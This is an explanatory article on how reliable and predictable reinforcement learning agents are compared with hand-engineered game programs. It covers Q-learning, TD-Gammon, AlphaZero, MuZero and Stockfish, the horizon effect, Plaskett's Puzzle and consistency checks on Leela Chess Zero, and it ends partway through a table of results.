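# How Reliable and Predictable Are Agents That Learn a Task from Reward Alone?

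## What does it mean to learn a task from reward alone?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated workshop, and receives a number, called the reward, after its actions. Training then changes the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In an older approach, people write out how to do the task. For chess, they supplied the rules, a procedure for looking ahead and a formula for judging positions. Both approaches have produced programs that beat the best human players, and developers now also use reinforcement learning to train the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

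In practice, no agent learns from reward alone. A designer always decides what the agent observes, what it can do and what counts as success, and usually supplies much more. The amount varies widely, even among systems that people describe as self-taught.

### States, actions and returns

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment, and an action is something it can do in that situation. In a board game, the state is the position and an action is a move, as Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. The usual reward in chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including captures. If the designer also rewarded captures, the agent might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

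Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. In a video game the gap can be thousands of steps. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and usually counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward two steps later adds 0.81. For chess and Go, Plaat sets $\gamma$ to 1, so a win counts the same however long it takes.

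A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It can be a lookup table, a neural network or a long search through possible futures, and it may give a probability for each action instead of a single choice. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

The standard mathematical model of learning from reward, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Designers sometimes have to arrange for that to be roughly true. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari 2600 video games. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so they gave the agent the last four frames together.

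### One update, worked by hand

A robot is in a corridor with two squares, A and B, and a charging dock to the right of B. In each square it can go left or right. Going left from A leaves it where it is. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. For each pair of square and action, the robot keeps a table entry with its estimate of the return from taking that action there. All four estimates start at 0.

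After each step the agent corrects one number, using a rule that researchers call Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Here $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

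In the first episode the robot happens to go right twice. The step from A to B earns nothing, and every estimate at B is still 0, so the entry for "A, right" stays at 0. The step from B to the dock earns 1, so "B, right" rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second episode the robot goes right twice again. This time the step from A leads to a square whose best estimate is 0.5, so some of the value of reaching the dock passes back to "A, right", which becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. "B, right" rises to 0.75. If the robot keeps trying both actions in both squares, "A, right" approaches 0.9, "B, right" approaches 1, and both entries for going left approach 0.81. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate then heads for the dock from either square.

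The final table holds four numbers that happen to lead the robot to the dock in this corridor. It has no entry for "dock" or "battery". If someone moves the dock to the far left, the robot will still go right until more training corrects the numbers.

The robot also has to try actions that do not look best, or it might never find the dock. For this reason, Mnih and colleagues had their agents begin by acting entirely at random, then reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

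A table only works for tiny tasks. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) estimates that backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ possible states. Practical systems therefore replace the table with a neural network that computes an estimate from a description of the state. A table entry that training never updated keeps its starting value, so it is easy to identify. A network, however, gives a confident-looking number for every state, including states unlike any in training, where no reward has ever corrected it.

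### What the designer still supplies

A designer can contribute about seven things to an agent's training. They choose the observations and the available actions. They may write in the rules, either for the agent to plan with or only as a simulator for it to practise in, and may write an evaluation function, the part of a game program that scores a position without playing it out. The designer also chooses the reward and the situations in which the agent trains, and may provide examples of people doing the task.

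IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got nearly all of its task structure from people. Its engineers set out to build into a chip every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added more terms to address known weaknesses of computer players. Together, 480 of these chips examined an average of 200 million positions a second using alpha-beta search, which looks ahead but skips lines of play already known to be worse than an alternative.

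This kind of engineering depends on experts being able to explain what they know. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder. After the program made some bad positional moves, Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with them, hoping to write a fix. The player answered only that you just don't play like that.

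TD-Gammon, which Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. It started from random weights, and its early games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, where people need fifty or sixty. The network scored the position after each legal move and chose the best one for whichever side was to play. An update much like the one in the corridor then moved each estimate towards the next one, and the final estimate towards the actual result. A network given only the raw board as input reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That equalled Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features such as the strength of a blockade. TD-Gammon reached the level it is famous for only when Tesauro gave those features to the self-taught network. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against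 the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon never learned when to double the stakes, so Tesauro added a formula from the 1970s for that after training.

AlphaZero dispensed with the hand-made features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and trained a separate copy for each game, from random play. Its network takes a position $s$ and puts out two things: a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an expected result, $v$. A tree search uses both to explore promising lines and returns better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training then minimises

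$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The copy trained on chess did not lose once in 100 games against Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016.

The reward enters that formula only through $z$. The other training target, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, comes from a search that plays out moves according to the rules, so a good part of AlphaZero's training signal depends on rules that people programmed in. The rules also determine how the program encodes the board and scores a finished game. An earlier version for Go also relied on the game's symmetry. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so the designers turned each training position into eight. Silver and colleagues dropped this step because chess and shogi lack the symmetry.

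MuZero, from the same company, also has to learn what its moves lead to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected functions. The first turns past observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third predicts move probabilities and a value from an internal state. MuZero searches through these internal states instead of real positions. Training requires them only to give accurate predictions of reward, value and move choice, not to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The games it practised on still followed the true rules, but it had to look ahead without them. How well the learned model works seems to depend on the task.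 In Go, longer searches helped as much as they would with the true rules, while on Atari games the benefit was small and levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that a less accurate model may be the reason.

The Atari agents of 2013 are the usual example of learning from pixels and score. Mnih and colleagues gave them the screen, the changes in score, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions, and used the same network design and training settings for all seven games. The agents beat earlier learning systems on six of the games and a human expert on three. They had no written rules and did no planning. They were model-free, meaning that they learned which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what the environment will do next, a distinction that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also applies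 to newer systems. The designers still made choices that bear on the task. They turned the picture grey, shrank it and cropped it to the playing area. They had the agent choose an action only every few frames and repeat it in between. During training, they also replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, which kept learning stable across games with very different scoring. As Mnih and colleagues note, this means the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

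When rewards are very rare, designers may also choose the situations in which an agent trains. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which random exploration seldom earns a reward. They started the agent from points that human players had reached, and its results were substantially better than those of earlier learning methods. Human play thus influenced where in the game the agent practised, although the reward was unchanged.

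Language-model agents are harder to classify, though they fit the terms of reinforcement learning easily. In the mapping given by *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model, which gives a probability for every possible token. A second model often supplies the reward by scoring whole responses, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For tasks like programming, an automatic test can supply the reward instead.

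The updates used for language models differ from the one in the corridor example. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), common methods adjust the policy directly and keep no table or network of values. One of them, ReMax, samples a response and compares its reward with that of a baseline response, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely token. ReMax then makes the sampled response more probable if its reward was higher than the baseline's and less probable if it was lower. To turn such a model into an agent, developers add a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

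This training starts with a model that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text and can produce working code and plausible plans. The reward therefore mostly selects among behaviours the model could already produce, whereas an Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random.

| System | Rules for looking ahead | Evaluation of positions | Human examples or knowledge | Reward |
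|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | written in | written by hand | terms from chess books | none |
| TD-Gammon, raw board | written in | learned | none | result of the game |
| TD-Gammon, strongest versions | written in | learned | expert features, doubling formula | result of the game |
| AlphaZero | written in | learned | none | result of the game |
| MuZero | learned | learned | none | result or game score |
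| Atari agents of 2013 | no look-ahead | learned | none | score changes, cut to ±1 |
| Language-model agents | none written in | usually no separate one | vast amounts of text | scoring model or automatic test |

Plaat orders game-playing methods in much the same way, from those that use the structure of the problem directly to those that learn features from examples. The systems in the table don't fit a single ranking, though. MuZero gets fewer rules than AlphaZero, but its designers still built in a tree search, which the Atari agents lack. A language-model agent may be given no rules and still bring more human knowledge to a task than Deep Blue did.

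Even the learned parts of a system are not always learned from reward. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes how Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation up to version 11 and a neural network from version 12 on. Stockfish's developers trained that network to predict what the hand-written evaluation would yield after a moderately deep search.

"Reward alone" is therefore a loose label for agents that learn from reward to different degrees. Even under the hypothesis that reward is enough to produce all the abilities of intelligence, people still choose the reward and the world in which the agent earns it. It is useful to ask which parts of a particular agent's task people wrote down, because they can inspect and correct those parts directly. They can mostly study what the agent learned from reward only by testing it.

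### Reliability, robustness and predictability

People who call an agent trustworthy may mean that it is reliable, robust or predictable. Reliability is how consistently it does the intended task across training runs, situations and opponents. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when someone changes the situation or looks for weaknesses. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what it will do in situations where it hasn't been tested.

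The first measure of reliability is an average score, which can hide large differences between games. On a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, MuZero reached a mean of 4,999% and a median of 2,041% over 57 Atari games. The mean is higher because a minority of games had extremely high scores. MuZero beat the previous best system, R2D2, on both figures, but in only 42 of the 57 games. Because the training reward is a proxy for the task, evaluation should measure performance on the task itself. Mnih and colleagues, for example, trained their agents on clipped rewards but evaluated them on the unmodified games.

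The second measure is the spread across training runs. Training begins from random weights and includes random actions, so running the same code twice produces two different agents. Hand-written programs have no such spread because every copy is the same. A developer who trains five agents and reports only the best one gives readers little idea of how a sixth would perform. Reporting all five scores, or their range or standard deviation, requires no extra training.

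The natural measure of robustness is the worst case, the lowest score across a set of altered situations or hostile opponents. Testers try only the conditions they think of, and a more thorough search could find a lower score, so the measured worst case is an upper bound on the true one.

To measure predictability, researchers use a different experiment. They have people write down forecasts before a test, then count how many were right. The count means little without a baseline, because if a system passes 90 of 100 tests, a forecaster who knows nothing about it can be right 90 times by always answering "pass".

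An invented example shows how much reliability and predictability can differ. A depot owns two robot arms that sort parcels by destination. One uses a camera and a policy trained on reward, and the other reads barcodes and follows written rules. The engineers choose 20 changed conditions, such as dim light and crumpled boxes, and forecast whether each arm's score will stay within five points of normal under each one. They then test both arms.

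| | Camera arm | Barcode arm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct parcels in ordinary weeks | 99% | 93% |
| Range over five training runs | 98.6–99.3% | no training |
| Worst of the 20 conditions | 12% (glossy tape) | 45% (damp labels) |
| Conditions in which the score held | 12 | 12 |
| Correct forecasts out of 20 | 11 | 19 |

The camera arm is clearly more reliable in ordinary weeks, and retraining it gives nearly the same result each time. But glossy tape ruins its performance, and the engineers got only 11 of their 20 forecasts right, when predicting "holds" every time would have got 12. The barcode arm misplaces 7% of parcels even on a good day, and it isn't robust either, since damp labels halve its score. However, its engineers can nearly always predict when it will fail, and they can keep the labels dry. Which arm the depot should prefer depends on how much a misplaced parcel costs and how often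 conditions change, and the average score doesn't measure either.

It can be easy to predict that a strong player will win and very hard to predict how. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games and partly from self-play, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Plaat recounts the 37th move of the second game, which was so odd that many commentators took it for a mistake. It changed the course of the game, and AlphaGo won. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to the program the year before, later went through its records and found that only a few moves before move 37, its search had favoured a different continuation.

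## How do hand-engineered game programs work, and how do they fail?

A classical chess program has two main parts. A search plays out possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. Shannon described both parts in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), years before any program could play a complete game.

The search has to stop before the end of the game because chess has far too many lines of play to examine them all. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game gives about $10^{120}$. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

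### Searching a small tree

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. A positive score favours White. The three worst cases in the tree below come from Shannon's example, and the other scores are invented.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | +2 | −7 | +4 | −7 |
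| C | −6 | 0 | +2 | −6 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White should judge each move by its worst case and play A, which guarantees +1. Programmers call this rule minimax.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer while scoring fewer positions. It starts with A, scores all three replies and records that White can be sure of +1, a guaranteed score called alpha. It then turns to B. The first reply scores +2, so B could still be better than A, but the second scores −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or less, so the program skips the third reply because B is already worse than A. The first reply to C scores −6, so the program skips the other two. It has scored six positions instead of nine. Beta is the equivalent for Black, the score to which Black can already hold White. In deeper trees the program also abandons any position in which White could get more than beta, because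 Black would avoid it.

The saving depends on the order in which the program searches the moves. If it had started with C, then tried B and then A, it would have scored eight positions. With 30 moves in every position and a search six half-moves, or plies, deep (a ply is one turn by one player), plain minimax scores 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores about 54,000. Programmers therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves are good before the program searches them.

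Alpha-beta never changes the result of a search to a fixed depth, but programs also take shortcuts that can. Maharaj and colleagues describe two in Stockfish. Forward pruning drops lines that look hopeless. Late move reductions search later moves less deeply, on the assumption that the program has sorted the better moves to the front. When Stockfish reports a depth of 30, it has followed some lines further than that and others much less far.

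### Scoring a position by hand

Shannon's evaluation function is a weighted sum of features:

$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Delta M$$

Each $\Delta$ stands for White's count minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on one file), backward (left behind by their neighbours) and isolated (no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). $M$ is the number of legal moves. The king gets a weight of 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

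In one example endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, c7, f7 and h7.

| Feature | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 4 | +2.0 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 16 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | +1.4 |

White is a pawn down, but the formula still puts White ahead by 1.4 pawns because all of Black's pawns are isolated. This result depends heavily on the penalty for an isolated pawn. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the total would be −0.2 and Black would be slightly better. Shannon called the formula's weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and thought that experiments should settle them. He also warned that every principle of chess probably has a counterexample.

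Deep Blue applied the same idea with a far larger evaluation. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, its engineers said they aimed for very few weaknesses, all of them difficult to exploit. If a new weakness turned up, they could handle it with extra programmable hardware outside the main chip. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credit Deep Blue's success to a database of grandmaster games and to search extensions, which follow selected lines beyond the normal depth.

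### The horizon effect

A formula like Shannon's only makes sense in a quiet position. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting pieces shows White a queen ahead. Programs therefore continue the search through captures until nothing is left to take, which is called quiescence search.

This step has a gap, which Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the horizon effect. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example where Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. The program searches three half-moves ahead and then looks only at captures. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black advances a pawn to c4 and the bishop has nowhere to go. The program finds that line and rejects it. Then it tries pushing a pawn to e5 first. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which uses up the three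 half-moves. Black can still win the bishop by moving the pawn to c4, but the search misses this because the move isn't a capture. The program therefore evaluates the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

On the next turn the threat is still there, and the same calculation leads the program to give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, until a good position was hopeless. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), updated from a 1983 article, shows an endgame that Black wins easily by letting a rook go. Many programs of that time would instead give away four pawns, one after another, to delay losing the rook, and end up with a draw.

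Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one of his positions, White can prepare a pawn's promotion so that Black cannot prevent it. A program searching three half-moves pushes the pawn at once, because the gain then falls within its search, and Black can give up a knight to stop the pawn. White is still winning but now has to checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

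Searching deeper only moves the horizon. Richard Greenblatt's chess program, the best known of the 1960s, checked each new best line two half-moves further. This exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but Berliner pointed out that it misses slower ones.

People who understood the horizon effect could use it to set traps. Friedel tested a popular 1983 chess computer on a position in which White can take a knight for free but then loses to Black's pawns. Because he knew how the program chose its moves, he moved his king away from the knight instead. The computer's winning plan now allowed White to come back and take the knight, so the computer gave up a pawn to delay losing the knight and soon gave up its other pawn, which made the game a draw.

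### Missing concepts, bad weights and bugs

An evaluation function can only take account of what its terms describe. Berliner described a king and pawn endgame in which programs earned points for a central king. They would walk the king to the middle, find no better square, and shuffle it back. Even a weak human player would look for a way round the side to attack Black's pawns. Berliner added that giving each side one more pawn, with the two blocking each other, would make the endgame a draw, although White would still be a pawn ahead.

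Closed positions, in which locked pawns leave the pieces few ways through, caused similar trouble. In a 2008 game that Klein describes, the program Rybka had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after 174 moves, so it scored a draw by repetition as worse than playing on. It avoided the draw with a bad move and eventually lost. Fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that extra material can't break, are hard for the same reason. Stockfish's developers were still working on them in January 2026, when they reported that version 18 evaluated fortresses and detected stalemates significantly better than earlier versions.

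Very long wins cause a different problem, because the program's evaluation may not indicate that a win exists. Berliner cites a checkmate that a former world champion found while playing 20 games at once. It began with a queen sacrifice and took 19 half-moves, at a time when the best programs searched about five half-moves ahead. Berliner believed that 99% of chess masters would solve it.

Badly chosen weights produce milder and more regular faults. Klein describes the mid-1990s chess program Fritz as a "pawn snatcher", strong at tactics and poor at judging positions. Garry Kasparov used Fritz to get an idea of how computers played. In the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, the program improved its position when it could have won a pawn, and Kasparov hinted that a person had intervened. He later wrote that he had been wrong, and Klein notes that even other programs released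 in 1997 could find the move. Kasparov seems to have expected Deep Blue to share Fritz's habits, although the two hand-engineered programs had different weights.

Kasparov also mistook an ordinary bug for deep calculation. On move 44 of the first game, Deep Blue made a rook move that puzzled him and his team. After long analysis, they concluded that the machine must have calculated a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, the program had malfunctioned. Bugs can persist for years when only a rare combination of circumstances triggers them. Stockfish 18 fixed one that involved a repeated position, a pinned piece and the special pawn capture called en passant.

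### Plaskett's Puzzle

Gijs van Breukelen composed this chess problem in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players in the press room of a tournament in Brussels. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it. Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, found the answer during a break in the park. White is well behind in material but wins by making sacrifices and promoting pawns to pieces other than queens.

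Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 on the puzzle. At depth 30, after 77 seconds, the program rated White 2.84 pawns behind, or about 16% likely to win. Its top five moves did not include the winning first move, a knight check on f6. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it ranked that move first with a score of +3.99, or about a 91% chance of winning.

The original puzzle has a flaw that lets Black escape checkmate, although White still wins. In a corrected version White can force mate within 30 half-moves, but Stockfish found it only at a reported depth of 37. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to how the program searches. On the third move of the solution, White gives check with a bishop and leaves a knight for Black's king to take. Other moves keep more material, so the program probably sorted the bishop check near the end of its list, and late move reductions then cut short the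 search of the line that followed it. This shortcut, which probably delayed the solution, was hand-written, although Stockfish 14 already used a neural network to score positions.

Composed puzzles are meant to be hard, so this test can't show how often such reversals happen in ordinary games. It does show that a score at depth 30 can be wrong about who is winning, and that you can't tell from the score alone when this is the case.

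Maharaj and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero. Leela examined 60 million positions in the corrected puzzle without finding the mate, although they estimated that it had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. Its network gave the winning move a probability of 7.4%, and Leela spent 92.5% of its search on a different knight move. Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. A developer can look up the rule that made Stockfish neglect the key line, but Leela's low probability came from its network's weights, which contain no such rule.

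### How far people can trace the errors

Programmers can identify the cause of many of these failures. The program that "saved" its bishop looked only at captures after three half-moves, and a programmer could extend that rule to cover attacks on trapped pieces. To check the explanation of Plaskett's Puzzle, a developer could switch off late move reductions and run the search again. Fixing a known cause can still have drawbacks, because a search without reductions examines many more positions and so can't look as far ahead in the same time.

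The weights in Stockfish's old evaluation are harder to explain than its chess concepts. Experts wrote the concepts, but the developers tuned the weights with Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games between versions of the program (60,000 in one test). If they chose a penalty's value because that version won more often, they may have no chess reason for it. Changing one weight can also alter which lines the search cuts short, which can affect play in positions that seem to have little to do with that weight.

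Deep searches can also behave in ways their programmers would not expect from minimax. The team behind Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, found that it played better when it searched 19 half-moves ahead than 21 or 23, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*.

Shannon noted that a program's designer can in principle work out its move in any position, but that the calculation would take far too long. The designer of a hand-engineered program can therefore often say what kind of mistake it will make, and explain one afterwards. Predicting which positions it will get wrong is much harder, and Berliner called the errors caused by the horizon effect unpredictable.

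### Where programs come with guarantees

A program can play perfectly if someone has worked out every position it will meet. Researchers have done this for chess positions with few pieces and stored the results in endgame tablebases. They start with every position in which one side is checkmated and work backwards. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent. They apply these two rules repeatedly until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

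Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used the tables for six pieces to identify mistakes in millions of human moves. They chose tables over a chess engine because an engine can't guarantee that the move it picks is best. Tables for seven pieces already took more than 100 terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces. The tables' guarantee also covers only the rules their builders included. Anderson and colleagues mention complications with two of the draw rules, although these hardly affected their study.

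Checkers is small enough to solve from the starting position. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Chinook project leader Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The proof doesn't need to examine every position, because showing that a player can avoid losing takes only one good answer to each move the opponent might make, until the game reaches a position in a database. According to Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*, that database covers 39 trillion positions with ten pieces on the board, and Chinook cannot lose once the game reaches one of them.

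Even this guarantee depended on careful engineering. Kenneth Chang wrote in a news report on the proof that the computers miscopied a single bit every few months. Such an error could have invalidated the result, so whenever the team caught one, they restarted the calculation from that point. A checkers hobbyist later confirmed major parts of the proof with a separate program.

Shannon estimated that chess has around $10^{43}$ positions, more than $10^{22}$ times as many as checkers. Outside the tablebases, chess programs still have to rely on an evaluation that may be wrong.

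### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could score positions in place of the hand-written formula. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo rating points. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program for a while used the network to score positions in which material was fairly even and the old formula for the rest, because the formula was faster.

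By 2023 the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, so a program using it would score about 19% against one using the network. Stockfish's developers removed it from the code that summer, and version 16.1, in early 2024, was the first release without it.

Stockfish's network did not learn from reward alone. Its first versions learned from Stockfish's own scores, so much of what they learned came from the hand-written evaluation they later replaced. For version 19, released in 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network learned from games against itself, as AlphaZero's did. The results of games therefore influence Stockfish's evaluation only indirectly.

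People still design much of the program. Its alpha-beta search is hand-written and examines more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. The program continues to win the main engine tournaments. The developers also choose what the network receives as input. In version 18 they added features that mark which pieces are under threat. In version 19 they removed some of these as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns. Version 19 also checks that a position is valid before analysing it, and stops with an error message if it isn't.

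Repairs to the evaluation have changed more. Deep Blue's engineers planned to fix each new weakness by adding a term. Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly, but the network performed poorly in some positions. The developers removed this smaller network entirely for version 19.

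## Are learned players less reliable than hand-engineered ones at the same game?

From 2017 until mid-2020, matches between the leading chess engines compared hand-written knowledge with learned knowledge. Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula, while AlphaZero and then Leela Chess Zero used networks trained by self-play. Stockfish is now partly a learned program, so matches between today's leading engines no longer make that comparison. The earlier matches show which kind of program scored more points. To measure the programs' reliability from move to move, researchers have searched their evaluations for contradictions. They have also tested learned players on simpler games, including one with a complete mathematical solution.

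### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero won 28 games of its 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017 and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, so it relied on its network to pick out the few lines worth following. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers reports grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave's observation that in most of the games AlphaZero was winning, Stockfish's score stayed level for about 20 moves and then fell quickly. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had apparently missed long-term advantages that AlphaZero's network had picked up.

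Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers that AlphaZero's result against Stockfish did not mean much. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending extra time at critical moments. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on 64 processor threads, more than anyone had properly tested. It had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already searched, which Romstad considered far too little for that many threads. AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips, which nobody else could buy. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

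Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a longer match that met most of these objections.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games won, drawn and lost by AlphaZero | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | one minute per move | three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for searched positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
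| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Equivalent lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead roughly halved. AlphaZero had changed too, so the fairer conditions may not explain the whole difference. But AlphaZero still won clearly, and according to chess24, Stockfish had the same configuration as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs.

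*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) describes several shorter matches that DeepMind also played. A newer version of Stockfish did no better than the old one. With a strong opening book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games as white but still lost the match. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. The programs ran on different hardware, so an exactly fair comparison is impossible, but a tenfold time handicap is a large margin.

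Stockfish had caught up with Leela by 2020. Leela won season 17 of the TCEC, but Stockfish beat it in the final of season 18 by 53.5 to 46.5, with 23 wins to 16, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. That was shortly before Stockfish adopted a neural network, so a hand-written evaluation with a very fast search could still beat a learned player in a long match. Stockfish has kept its lead since then. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela*, a fan archive, lists 262 wins for Stockfish, 100 for Leela and 606 draws. But Stockfish 18 also has a learned evaluation, so these games are not evidence for hand-written evaluation.

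### Checking chess programs for contradictions

A player can win nearly every match and still misjudge many positions. Outside small endgames nobody knows the true value of a chess position, so testers can't simply mark a program's scores right or wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got round this by looking for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a program gives them very different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong. They used four rules:

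- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- Swapping the two sides, so that White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, should leave the score unchanged for the player to move.
- Playing the move that the program itself recommends should leave the score about the same, because the score already assumes good play.

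For the rotated and reflected boards, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 pawnless positions with four pieces on each side, because such positions are rare in master games. They transformed each position in seven ways and recorded the largest difference in Leela's score. For the other checks, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from a database of master games. Leela ran 400 simulations per position, enough for superhuman play. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.5 is the difference between an even position and one where a player can expect 75% of the points.

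| Check | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

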